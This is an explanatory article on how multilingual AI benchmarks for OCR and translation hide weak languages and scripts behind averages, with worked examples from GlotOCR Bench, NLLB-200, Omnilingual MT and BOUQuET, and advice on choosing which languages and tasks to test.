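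Both numbers can be right. The FLORES languages use only 31 scripts, so most of the scripts that dots.ocr can't read are missing from that test, and a script used by many languages counts many times. A result like "5.7% error across 200 languages" is therefore weak evidence of how many scripts a system can read.

Meng and colleagues also found that part of the error was avoidable, because dots.ocr sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Rerunning those cases with more randomness in the output cut the average CER from 7.9% to 5.7%, with large gains in Hangul, traditional Chinese and Hebrew. The same fault may partly explain dots.ocr's fairly weak results in *GlotOCR Bench* on Hangul (76%, where Gemini gets 100%) and Hebrew (55%).

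### What failure looks like

When a system can't read a script, it usually outputs text in a different script. Averaged over all scripts and systems, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script, 13.1% were junk such as strings of repeated digits, and only 6.0% were empty. About one output in eight was in the right script. None of the 14 systems ever produced the right script for 103 of the 158 scripts.

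*Off-target output* is text in a different language or script from the one requested. In this test, it was often in a related script. Syriac tended to come out as Arabic, Coptic as Greek, and Newa, a script of Nepal, as Devanagari. Other substitutions had less to do with resemblance. For example, Ogham, an early Irish script made of strokes along a line, came out almost entirely as Latin.

This kind of failure is worse than an empty page. Someone who runs thousands of scans through an OCR system will probably notice blank files, but fluent Arabic in place of Syriac may go unnoticed until someone who reads Syriac looks at it. On average, dots.ocr returned nothing for 42.1% of images and the wrong script for 38.3%, while olmOCR-2 never returned an empty result and used the wrong script 81.7% of the time. Both kinds of failure score zero on Acc@5.

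A program can detect when a model answers in the wrong script, so developers have little excuse for not checking. But this check catches only some of the failures. GPT-4.1 answered in the right script for every Ethiopic and Khmer image, but transcribed none of them to within 5%. olmOCR-2 did the same in Telugu, and Gemini in Thaana.

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 would do better with more information about the text. Along with each image, they gave it the names of the language and script and a list of every character in the text. They left out texts of fewer than ten characters, for which the list would have revealed too much of the answer, and this left 149 scripts.

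Giving GPT-4.1 the full list of characters raised Acc@5 by only 0.7 points on average. Accuracy was unchanged in 125 scripts, rose in 21 and fell in three. Han gained more than 20 points because the model had been replacing rare characters with similar-looking common ones, which the list ruled out. Coptic and a few others rose from near zero to between 5% and 10%. So for most scripts, the model fails because it can't match the shapes to the characters even with the list, not because it has failed to identify the script. This result is for one model, and a model trained on more of a script might benefit more from the list.

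### How far the results carry

The test images are synthetic, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on real documents. The six best systems all did worse on the degraded images, in every tier. In Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its score and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. Real pages also have columns, tables, stains and handwriting, which are absent from a test of single printed sentences.

The range of fonts is narrow outside Latin. There were 1,907 font families available for Latin and a median of one for the low-tier scripts. A score of 69% in a script with one font may only show how well the model reads that font. Training could also inflate future scores. Kargaran and colleagues state on the dataset's page that the licence forbids training on the test images but allows developers to make training images from other text with the same program. A model trained that way could do very well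 on the benchmark and still struggle with a printed book.

Tests on real pages exist for some scripts. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center's *Tibetan OCR Leaderboard* uses 472 pages and shows how each system's error rate varies from page to page, instead of only an average. A page that a system skips counts as completely wrong, so a system can't improve its score by skipping hard pages.

Some of the samples are tiny. Two scripts, Pau Cin Hau and Psalter Pahlavi, have one sentence each, and a zero on one sentence is very weak evidence. Yet in the per-script average, each of those sentences counts as much as all 4,000 Latin sentences. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that nearly every system failed even to produce the right script in these cases. That argument is fair for scripts with 30 or 40 sentences but doesn't help much for those with one or two.

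A more serious objection is that the list mixes living scripts with dead ones. Egyptian hieroglyphs, cuneiform and the undeciphered Linear A count the same as Khmer, as does Shavian, an alphabet invented for English in the twentieth century. The 12.5% per-script average therefore understates how well Gemini serves people today. Mongolian is traditionally written vertically, but the program could only draw it horizontally, so its score of zero is partly due to the test.

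Dropping the ancient scripts would raise the average, but Gemini also fails on scripts in use today. It scores zero on N'Ko and Adlam in West Africa, Ol Chiki and Meitei in India, Tifinagh in North Africa, and Cherokee. It scores below a third on Ethiopic, Khmer and the Myanmar script, which together have tens of millions of users.

Finally, the study did not test the strongest systems available. Flash-Lite is the low-cost version of Gemini 3.1, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Kargaran and colleagues planned to add more models to an online leaderboard, but they name only other OCR models, not large general-purpose ones. Better models may well read scripts that these 14 could not.

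Results for larger models on other tests suggest that big differences remain. In *METATR* (2026), which combines many collections of documents, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 1.1% on a Czech set, 21.0% on an Arabic one and 83.5% on a Chinese one. GPT-5.1's error rates on the same sets were 6.6%, 77.1% and 97.4%. Language can't be the only reason for these differences, since Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 5.0% on CASIA, another collection of Chinese text. *MUDIDI* (2026), a test on multilingual dictionaries, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 4% on one dictionary and 54% on another.

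### How few scripts other benchmarks cover

Most OCR benchmarks could not have revealed these failures because they don't include the scripts. A system could score highly on any of the four benchmarks described here and still fail completely in more than 100 scripts. OmniDocBench covers English and Chinese. OCRBench v2 is largely limited to Latin and Chinese script. CC-OCR covers ten or eleven languages (counts differ), including Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. *MDPBench* (2026) covers 17 languages, includes photographed pages, and found that systems did markedly worse on non-Latin scripts.

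A benchmark can also cover many languages and still have an average that hides weak results. *MORE* (2026) has pages from real PDFs in 149 languages, more than half of which use Latin script. The top-scoring system, HunyuanOCR, averages 92.4% across six tasks, such as reading text, tables and formulas. (The researchers disclose that they work for Tencent, which develops HunyuanOCR.) On text alone, scored by similarity to the correct transcription, HunyuanOCR gets 97.5% in Latin script but 63.1% in a group of 20 languages that *MORE* labels "Sanskrit", which includes Bengali, Khmer and Thai.

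HunyuanOCR's average of 89.3% for text covers only 143 of the benchmark's 149 languages. The other six, which include Amharic, Burmese, Sinhala and Tibetan, count towards the total but have no text items. In *GlotOCR Bench*, HunyuanOCR scored 71% in Tibetan script, 18% in Ethiopic (used for Amharic), 16% in Myanmar (used for Burmese) and 2% in Sinhala. The two tests use different measures, but including these languages would very likely have lowered the average.

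## Translation: a worked case from 200 to 1,600 languages

In 2022, Meta AI announced NLLB-200 (No Language Left Behind), a model that translates between 200 languages. Meta AI reported an average gain of 44% over the previous best system across about 10,000 directions of FLORES-101, a set of sentences that translators had put into 101 languages. A direction is an ordered pair of languages, so English to Zulu and Zulu to English count as two.

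The 44% gain is in BLEU, an older measure than chrF++. BLEU counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in an output also appear in the reference translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. Meta used a variant, spBLEU, which splits text into pieces of words so that it also works for languages written without spaces between words. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average rose from 16.7 to 24.0.

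That headline comparison excludes about half of the 200 languages, although these were the main news. Meta tested them on a larger set, FLORES-200.

Translation into and out of English hardly affects the 44% either. The 101 languages form 10,100 directions, and only 200 of them include English. The earlier system was weakest on the other 98%, averaging 16.4, and NLLB-200 improved on that by 45%. The gain was 28% for translation from English and 24% for translation into English.

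The average also hides large differences between languages. Translating from English, NLLB-200 averaged a BLEU score of 34.0 but scored 13.8 in Yoruba and 11.5 in Wolof. BLEU scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the gains within each language were just as uneven. Compared with an earlier Meta model tuned for African languages, NLLB-200's score rose from 4.0 to 33.6 in Hausa but only from 13.4 to 13.8 in Yoruba. In Swahili it scored 37.9, below the 40.1 of its rival MMTAfrica. The Wolof score rose by 40%, close to the headline figure, but only from 8.2 to 11.5, which is still very low. The announcement nevertheless credited NLLB-200 with "high-quality results" in 55 African languages.

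It is possible to print a score for every translation direction. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) gives an earlier model's scores in a grid, with a row for each source language and a column for each target language.

### One average, five tiers

In March 2026, Meta researchers published translation models that cover more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compares them with other systems and breaks the scores down by resource tier. The tiers depend on how many translated sentence pairs the researchers have for a language: over 50 million for the high tier, over 1 million for the mid tier, over 40,000 for the low tier, over 1,000 for the very low tier, and fewer than that for the "zero" tier. A translated Bible and one other source together provide about 40,000 pairs.

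Their newest test set, BOUQuET, covers 275 language varieties. Linguists wrote its paragraphs from scratch in eight languages other than English, and translators put them into the rest. Here are the chrF++ scores of six systems translating from English. OMT-LLaMA and OMT-NLLB are the new Meta models.

| System | High | Mid | Low | Very low | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Varieties in the tier* | *23* | *72* | *79* | *48* | *53* | |
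| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 32.8 |
| OMT-NLLB | 61.1 | 47.6 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 28.9 |
| Tower+ | 58.9 | 26.9 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 21.3 |

Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, averages 28.9, which is less than half its score in the high tier and about twice its score in the bottom two tiers. The average would lead someone who needs French to wrongly reject Gemma 3, and someone who needs a very-low-resource language to expect far too much of it.

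The 28.9 is roughly a per-language average. Weighting the tier scores by the number of varieties gives 27.5 rather than 28.9, so the set of languages behind the table probably differs a little from the published counts. Giving each tier equal weight would give 30.8.

The ranking also depends on the tier. GPT-OSS 120B leads in the high tier, OMT-NLLB in the mid tier, and OMT-LLaMA in the low and very low tiers. LLaMA 3 70B, a general-purpose model with no special training in translation, leads in the zero tier at 14.3.

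That last result probably means very little. All the systems score between 8 and 15 in the zero tier, and chrF++ rarely falls to zero, because wrong text in the right alphabet still shares names and short runs of letters with the reference. NLLB-200 supports few if any of the zero-tier languages, and when it didn't support a language, the researchers had it translate into the most closely related one it did support. Its 13.2 is therefore roughly what a translation into a related language scores.

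A tier average can also hide good results. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with almost no translated text do as well as high-resource languages, apparently because they closely resemble one of them.

### Why Gemma 3 scores 38 on another test

On FLORES+, an expanded version of FLORES-200, Gemma 3 averages 38.1 when translating from English, nine points more than on BOUQuET. The two benchmarks cover different languages and texts, though the model and the measure are the same.

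FLORES+ has fewer of the hardest languages. The bottom two tiers make up 34 of its 213 varieties (16%), compared with 101 of 275 (37%) in BOUQuET. If BOUQuET had the same mix of tiers as FLORES+, Gemma 3's tier scores would average about 33 instead of 27.5. The mix of languages therefore accounts for roughly six of the nine points.

The rest comes from differences within the tiers. In the low tier, Gemma 3 scores 31.5 on FLORES+ and 24.0 on BOUQuET. In the very low tier, it scores 26.4 and 14.8. In the high tier, however, it scores lower on FLORES+ (58.6) than on BOUQuET (62.6), so FLORES+ is not simply the easier text.

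One possible reason is that the two tests use different languages to represent the same tier. Developers have been collecting data for the FLORES languages since 2022, and a very-low-resource language on that list has probably had more attention than one that isn't. Another is that FLORES+ draws on Wikipedia, travel guides and news, while BOUQuET covers eight other kinds of writing and more levels of formality. FLORES sentences have also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. The tier scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each of these contributes.

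### Reading a language and writing it

Tower+, a translation model with 72 billion parameters, has the best BOUQuET score of any system for translation from high-resource languages into English. But its overall average is six points below that of NLLB-200, which is years older and was tested in a version with 3 billion parameters.

| System | Into English, high tier | Into English, all | From English, all | Both directions |
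|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 40.6 | 32.8 | 36.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.5 | 37.9 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 65.3 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| Tower+ | 66.5 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 28.7 |

Most of Tower+'s deficit comes from translating out of English, especially into the 72 mid-tier languages, where it scores 26.9 and NLLB-200 scores 46.8. Into English, Tower+ and NLLB-200 score almost the same from low-tier languages (31.7 and 32.1) and very-low-tier ones (25.2 and 25.5), although Tower+ is much worse at translating into these languages.

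Averaging the two directions can also make different systems look alike. NLLB-200 and Gemma 3 are half a point apart overall, but Gemma 3 translates better into English and NLLB-200 translates better out of it. An aid agency should prefer Gemma 3 for reading messages from the public and NLLB-200 for sending out instructions.

Every system in the table scores higher when translating into English than out of it. This makes sense, because a model can often work out the gist of an unfamiliar language from related languages and then write it in English, which it handles well. To write in the unfamiliar language, it must have learned that language's spellings and word forms. But the chrF++ scores are weak evidence that translation into English is better, since scores against English references and scores against, say, Wolof references aren't on quite the same scale.

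Human ratings are better evidence. Alastruey and colleagues had three people rate each translation from 1 to 5, mainly for whether it kept the meaning, in 57 directions. In each direction, the raters compared a system based on OMT-LLaMA with its strongest rival. For this comparison, the researchers merged the tiers into two groups, divided at a million sentence pairs. The rivals averaged 2.69 from lower-resource into higher-resource languages and 1.61 the other way round. The new systems averaged 3.26 and 2.99, which reduced the gap from 1.08 points to 0.27.

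These averages leave out the worst failures. In several directions, over 80% of the first batch of ratings were the lowest possible, so the researchers cancelled the rest of the work and dropped those directions. This was a reasonable way to save money, but keeping them would have lowered both systems' averages. Both systems still got mostly minimum scores in three of the remaining directions, including Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

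Many speakers need translation to and from a major regional language more than English. A K'iche' speaker in Guatemala, for example, is more likely to need Spanish. Alastruey and colleagues therefore also paired each language with a major language of its region. OMT-LLaMA averaged 35.8 when translating into these regional languages, compared with 40.6 into English. It averaged 30.0 when translating from the regional languages into the smaller ones, compared with 32.8 from English. Its scores for individual languages suggest that the target language usually causes more of the difficulty than the source language.

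### Output in the wrong language

Translation models also produce off-target output, and automatic measures often miss it. Many newer measures are neural networks that compare the meaning of a translation with that of the source or the reference. If a user asks for Batak Angkola, a language of Sumatra, and the model produces a good Indonesian translation instead, it can still get a high score because its meaning is right.

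Alastruey and colleagues corrected for this with GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text. They multiplied each score by GlotLID's confidence that the output was in the right language. If a translation into Batak Angkola scores 0.8 for meaning and GlotLID gives a 5% probability that it is in that language, the corrected score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

They then checked whether the correction brought the scores closer to human ratings, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if scores and ratings put the translations in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For translation from high-resource languages into the rest, the correlation for the best measure that needs no reference translation rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Between high-resource languages, where wrong-language output is rare, it stayed at about 0.62. The correlation for chrF++ fell slightly, from 0.414 to 0.404 over all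 directions, presumably because text in the wrong language already shares few letter sequences with the reference.

The correction depends on GlotLID recognising the language, which is hardest for small languages and closely related ones. For example, systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often produce Modern Standard Arabic. The human raters marked this down, but none of the automatic measures reflected it well. Even after correction, the correlation with the raters' scores is 0.47, which leaves a lot of disagreement.

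The test may have caused some of the wrong-language output. The researchers gave most models one simple prompt with the name of the language, and they acknowledge that better instructions or a few examples might have helped.

The leaderboard on Meta's *BOUQuET* page separately reports the probability that the output is in the right language. This is more useful than a corrected score alone, because readers can tell a bad translation from one in the wrong language.

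### Counting languages instead of averaging them

To find out how many languages the new models can translate from, Alastruey and colleagues used them to translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 languages. They chose the Bible because it is the only text with translations in enough languages. They then counted how many languages reached an average of 2.5 on the 1-to-5 scale, and how many reached 3.5. An average of 2.5 is "passable", meaning that the translation conveys the core of most sentences, and 3.5 is "good".

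| System | Passable or better | Good |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 440 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB | 416 | about 130 |
| NLLB-200 | 221 | about 130 |

The new models roughly doubled the number of languages from which a reader can get the gist, but barely increased the number they translate well. The average could not have shown this, because it can rise by the same amount whether translations improve from poor to passable or from passable to good. Although the title refers to 1,600 languages, OMT-LLaMA is passable in 28% of the Bible languages and good in 8%.

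The researchers predicted human ratings for these translations instead of collecting them. They first scored each translation with MetricX, a neural measure that compares a translation with its reference. To convert these scores to the human scale, they took translations into English that had both MetricX scores and human ratings, and fitted a curve on which a better score never predicts a worse rating. They then applied the curve to the Bible translations and averaged the predicted ratings for each language. They chose MetricX over their own measure, BLASER 3, because BLASER 3 shares a component with OMT-NLLB and might have biased the results in that model's favour.

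The counts are therefore rough estimates. The curve comes from few languages, since only 43 of the 161 human-rated translation directions involve English, and some of those are out of English. The researchers applied it to over a thousand languages that had no ratings. They also fitted it to BOUQuET's modern paragraphs but applied it to scripture. If MetricX gives translations of familiar verses higher scores than equally good translations of conversation, the counts will be too high.

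The Bible is also unusually familiar text for the models. The researchers trained theirs on other books of it and kept John for testing, but about 30% of the verses in John closely match verses elsewhere. A model may be able to reproduce the English for those verses from memory. Being able to follow the Gospel of John in 440 languages therefore doesn't show that a model can read text messages in all of them.

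As with Acc@5, the exact totals depend on the passing threshold, and the method can't reliably distinguish languages just below it from those just above. That the new models roughly doubled the number of passable languages is probably more reliable than the figure of 440, because most of these problems affect all three systems. But they may affect NLLB-200 to a different degree, because it was trained on a different mix of data.

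There is no matching count for translation out of English. When the researchers translated the Bible from English into the 1,560 languages, the older systems' output was close to random beyond their best 300 to 400 languages, while the new models' output was better than that for about 1,200. Better than random is a much lower bar than passable, but the researchers could not set a higher one because no automatic measure can judge grammar and fluency in most of these languages.

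### The leading closed models

Meta's comparison covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out the best-known commercial ones. Wang and colleagues include some commercial models in their test of translating Chinese text in images. They call the way an average hides weak languages the "masking effect of averaging".

Their results show only a mild version of it, because even the tier they label low-resource consists of major languages such as Russian. GPT-4o scored almost the same in the middle and bottom tiers, and about 8 points higher in the top one. On BOUQuET, scores in the top and bottom tiers typically differ by about 50 points.

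*VISTA-Bench* (2026), a newer test, gives three scores for image translation. On one of them, GPT-6 Astra got 83.4 for images in Hindi, 78.9 for English and 70.9 for Arabic, which suggests that a resource ranking explains little among languages this large.

Results for text have improved a great deal. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report from the Chinese company Tencent, compares its own translation models with the leading commercial ones. It covers 33 widely used languages and 64 lower-resource ones, all from FLORES-200. These are the scores out of 100 for translation to and from English:

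| Model | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 84.9 | 59.1 |

The smallest open-weight Gemma 4 model loses 26 points on the lower-resource languages, but the commercial models lose almost nothing. On this evidence, the best systems have nearly closed the gap between higher- and lower-resource languages, at least for languages that have been in a standard test set since 2022.

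The scores come from two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, which compare each translation with a reference and list its errors. Tencent checked this method against human ratings in eight translation directions of a shared task and between Chinese and English, which covers far fewer languages than the 97 being scored. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also scores its own translations. It has the highest overall average on this measure, but Claude Opus 5.5 comes first on a second measure judged by an OpenAI model.

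The gap between the two measures widens as the languages get harder. GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores differ by 3 points on the 33 languages and by 6 on the 64. On translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese, they differ by 20, with 92 on the first measure and 72 on the second. Different measures needn't give the same score, but a gap that grows this much suggests that at least one is unreliable for these languages.

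The averages could also hide failures. By the bound given earlier, an average of 93.8 over 64 languages allows up to seven of them to score 50 or less, though the real number is probably lower. The table also combines translation into and out of each language, so good results in one direction could hide poor translation into the language. The 97 languages are fewer than half of those in FLORES-200. *Hy-MT3* also leaves out the directions from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami in another test, a 2026 shared task.

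Other tests from 2026 found bigger gaps, using models at least a generation older. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on high-resource sequences, 89.9 on medium-resource ones and 75.4 on the two low-resource ones, which use African and South American languages. The next-best model on those two scored 43.7. Gemini's lead was about 32 points on the low-resource sequences but only about 10.5 on average over all eight sequences.

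*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compared general-purpose models with Google's and Microsoft's dedicated translation services. Google's service was best for most languages in both directions. GPT-5.4 translated better into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, but the general-purpose models were not competitive overall in low-resource languages. Some systems scored above 55 BLEU in high-resource languages but below 5 when translating from English into others, such as Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

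However, general-purpose models have overtaken NLLB-200. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), an AI judge preferred GPT-5.2-chat's translations to those of NLLB-200 an average of 94.8% of the time across 40 languages. The judge was GPT-5.4, from the same developer as GPT-5.2-chat, which may have raised that figure. GPT-5 averaged 94.4%, but over only 30 languages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

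*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of languages outside the usual test sets. It tested 19 models on translation between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, few of which appear in any large benchmark. The main score is the average of BLEU and chrF, a metric related to chrF++. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 26.9, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 24.9 and GPT-4.1 with 23.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, scored 20.9.

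Moore and colleagues also measured how much each model's score varied across languages. No model combined high scores with low variation, and the team concluded that current models were not yet reliable enough for large-scale use in these languages. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Siwu had the highest average score across all 19 models, at 25.7, and Nkonya had the lowest, at 11.7. Both are small languages, but Siwu scored higher than Twi and Ewe, which have far more speakers and more text online. All the test sentences come from the Bible, so Siwu's lead may be due more to how its Bible was translated than to how well the models handle the language.

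## Choosing which languages and tasks to test

An average includes only the languages that someone has tested. If a developer says a system supports 100 languages but tests only 20, the system could fail on all of the other 80 without lowering the average. Weighting the languages differently can't fix this, because the untested languages have no scores.

It is still possible to work out what the average leaves open. If a share q of the languages have scores, their average is m, and scores run from 0 to 1, then the average over all the languages lies between

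q × m and q × m + (1 − q)

If a benchmark tests 20 of 100 languages and they average 90%, the average across all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if every untested language scores zero, to 98%, if they all score 100%. The full average is probably not close to 18%, but the 20 scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

### What the existing benchmarks cover

The 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages, about 3% of the world's 7,000. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Many languages appear in only one, so nobody can check their results against a second dataset. How many is unclear, because Uppadhyay and colleagues give the share both as 36%, which would be about 79 languages, and as "48 of 219 (37%)", but 48 of 219 is 22%.

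Some parts of the world are barely represented in the audit. Oceania has over 1,400 living languages, but only two of them are included. The Khmer, Myanmar and Ethiopic scripts each appear in one to three benchmarks. Indo-European languages make up 38% of the 219 languages in the audit.

The gap in tasks is even wider. The audit sorts tests into 15 types, such as translation, question answering, coding and safety. The ten languages in Joshi and colleagues' top class have a median of 14 types, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have one to three. For class 0 languages, translation and sentiment classification (judging whether a text is positive or negative) account for more than half of the tests. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it tested a model in such a language after testing only whether the model could classify film reviews as positive or negative.

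Safety tests check, for example, whether a model refuses to give dangerous advice. They provide almost no evidence about class 0 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues' percentages imply about two pairings of a safety dataset with a class 0 language, compared with about 25 for the top class. Their reported total of only about 25 pairings therefore looks too low.

### How the choice of languages raises the score

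Leaving languages untested would matter less if the tested ones were typical. To check this, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, took four tests that existed in 7 to 15 languages and used the translation model NLLB-200 to translate them into 198. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), whether two sentences mean the same thing (PAWS-X), which of two events is the more likely cause or result of a third (XCOPA), and which of two endings fits a story (XStoryCloze).

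They then ran XLM-R and two later multilingual models, BLOOMz and AYA-101. For each model, they used the machine-translated questions to compare the average over the low-resource languages in the original benchmark with the average over all the low-resource languages in the larger set. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original benchmark's languages and the second is for the larger set.

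| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | AYA-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 74.4 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 75.5 |
| XCOPA | 66.4 / 61.7 | 63.0 / 54.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1 / 69.9 | 79.4 / 64.5 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

The benchmark's own languages gave the higher average in seven of the nine comparisons. Rajaee and colleagues put the overestimate at up to 4 points in their introduction and up to 8.7 in their conclusion, but the largest gap in their results is 14.9 points, for BLOOMz on XStoryCloze. The 8.7-point gap, for BLOOMz on XCOPA, may be more serious because it takes the model from 13 points above chance to about 4, on a two-choice test where guessing scores 50%. Someone who saw only the original languages would think the model had some ability in low-resource languages generally, when in most of them it was probably close to guessing.

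The table leaves out PAWS-X because none of its seven languages is low-resource by XLM-R's standard. XLM-R was trained on plenty of text in all seven, so the benchmark could not have shown a weakness in languages with less training data.

The pattern probably arises because languages that are easier to test, such as those with professional translators and existing datasets, usually also have more text online for a model to learn from.

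The size of the overestimate is less certain than its direction. NLLB-200 translates less well into languages with little data, so faulty questions may have lowered the scores in the added languages. But the study also left out languages in scripts absent from a model's training data, which removed 30 languages for BLOOMz. Including them would probably have widened the gap. AYA-101, the newest of the three models, shows little consistent bias, so the problem may be smaller for current models, but three models are too few to tell.

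### Claimed languages and tested languages

Developers' claims about language coverage have grown faster than the tests. Google says Gemma 3 covers more than 140 languages, and Alibaba says its Qwen3 models cover 119 languages and dialects. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both families in 61 languages, using 12 English benchmarks that GPT-4o had translated. The test is large by current standards, but it leaves at least 58 of Qwen3's languages and 79 of Gemma 3's without a score.

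Here are the averages over the benchmarks for two of the models, in their base versions:

| Model | English | Burmese | Swahili | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 59% | 42% | 39% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 46% | 50% | 48% |

The two models are equally good in English but 11 points apart in Swahili and Irish. Qwen3's 37% in Irish is a weak result, because the smallest models in the study, which are probably close to guessing, score about 30%. Model size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, since Qwen2.5-72B, an older and much larger model, scores 62% in English and only 42% in both Swahili and Irish.

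Han and colleagues conclude that models often fall short of their claimed coverage. Their results loosely support this, but the researchers don't set a pass mark or check each developer's list language by language. A claim like "supports 119 languages" is also hard to refute, because developers rarely say what a model must be able to do in a language to support it.

Han and colleagues say their benchmark covers the 61 languages with the most native speakers. But the list includes Icelandic, with a few hundred thousand speakers, and leaves out Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, with tens of millions each. Swahili is its only language from the family that covers most of sub-Saharan Africa. An average over the 61 languages is therefore very weak evidence of how well a system handles the languages of that region.

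### Why "low-resource" averages differ between papers

Many papers report an average for low-resource languages, which seems to solve the problem. However, researchers define the group in different ways:

| Source | What they count | What the low tier contains |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages | Classes 0 to 2, as the 2026 audit uses them |
| Kargaran and colleagues | How common a script is on the web | 148 of 158 scripts |
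| Alastruey and colleagues | Translated sentence pairs | 40,000 to 1 million pairs, with two tiers below it |
| Rajaee and colleagues | Share of a model's own training data | Above zero but under 0.1% |

Different papers can put the same language in different groups. Uppadhyay and colleagues call Swahili high-resource, apparently because so many datasets include it, while Han and colleagues put it in their low-resource tier. A system that averages 70% on "low-resource languages" in one paper may therefore be worse than one that averages 50% in another.

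Rajaee and colleagues' scheme has the advantage of measuring the data a model learned from. But it produces a different list of low-resource languages for each model, with 30 for XLM-R, 21 for BLOOMz and 57 for AYA-101. Languages with no training data go into a separate "unseen" group, which has 106 languages for XLM-R, so the low-resource average excludes the worst-served languages.

Tiers based on a model's own training data can also hide progress. Suppose a model scores 50% in each of ten low-resource languages, and its developer then adds enough Swahili text to raise that language's score to 80%. If the list of low-resource languages is fixed, their average rises to 53%. If the extra text moves Swahili into the middle tier, the low-resource average stays at 50%, and the middle tier's average falls if its other languages average above 80%.

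Some researchers use a continuous scale instead of tiers. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, which tests school arithmetic in 15 languages, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) measure a language's resources by its number of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They note that this measure is also imperfect, because text the archive labels as a small language is less likely to be usable or even to be in that language.

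No way of grouping languages suits every purpose. A report that uses tiers should say what the tiers measure and name the languages in each. Anyone comparing two systems should average their scores over the same languages.

### Drawing up the list

It is best to start with the languages the developer claims to support, plus any others that people write to the system in. Evaluators should then split each language by script, since a system may handle one script and fail in another. Each pair of language and script needs a test for every task that matters to users. Evaluators should mark missing results "untested" in the table, because a blank cell or a missing row is easy to overlook.

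Take an invented example. An Indian health service wants a chatbot in Hindi, Tamil, Odia, Manipuri and Santali. These five languages make seven pairs, because people often type Hindi in Latin letters and write Manipuri in both Bengali and Meitei script. The chatbot has to answer health questions, recognise emergencies, refuse to give dangerous advice and read photographs of leaflets. After collecting every result it can find, the service has this:

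| Language and script | Health questions | Emergencies | Dangerous advice | Leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | 94% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | untested | untested | untested | not needed |
| Tamil, Tamil | 90% | 88% | untested | 94% |
| Odia, Odia | 84% | untested | untested | untested |
| Manipuri, Bengali | 78% | untested | untested | untested |
| Manipuri, Meitei | untested | untested | untested | untested |
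| Santali, Ol Chiki | untested | untested | untested | untested |

The nine scores average 89%, and the service could truthfully say that they cover four of its five languages. But the service needs 27 scores, and by the formula above, the average of all 27 could be anywhere from 30% to 96%. Nearly half of the nine scores are for Hindi in Devanagari. Nobody has tested Santali, and only Hindi has a score for dangerous advice.

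The table also helps decide what to test next. Emergencies and dangerous advice should come first, since mistakes there can kill someone. Leaflets in the Meitei and Ol Chiki scripts also look risky, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not read any sentences in either script in *GlotOCR Bench*. If the service has to launch before the tests are done, it can leave out Santali until there are some results for that language.

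A good score on one task is weak evidence about another. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that doing well on their arithmetic questions doesn't show that a model is generally usable in a language. When they asked models to put the final answer in a box so that a program could find it, the models did so 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi, so following instructions is a separate skill that can be weaker in some languages.

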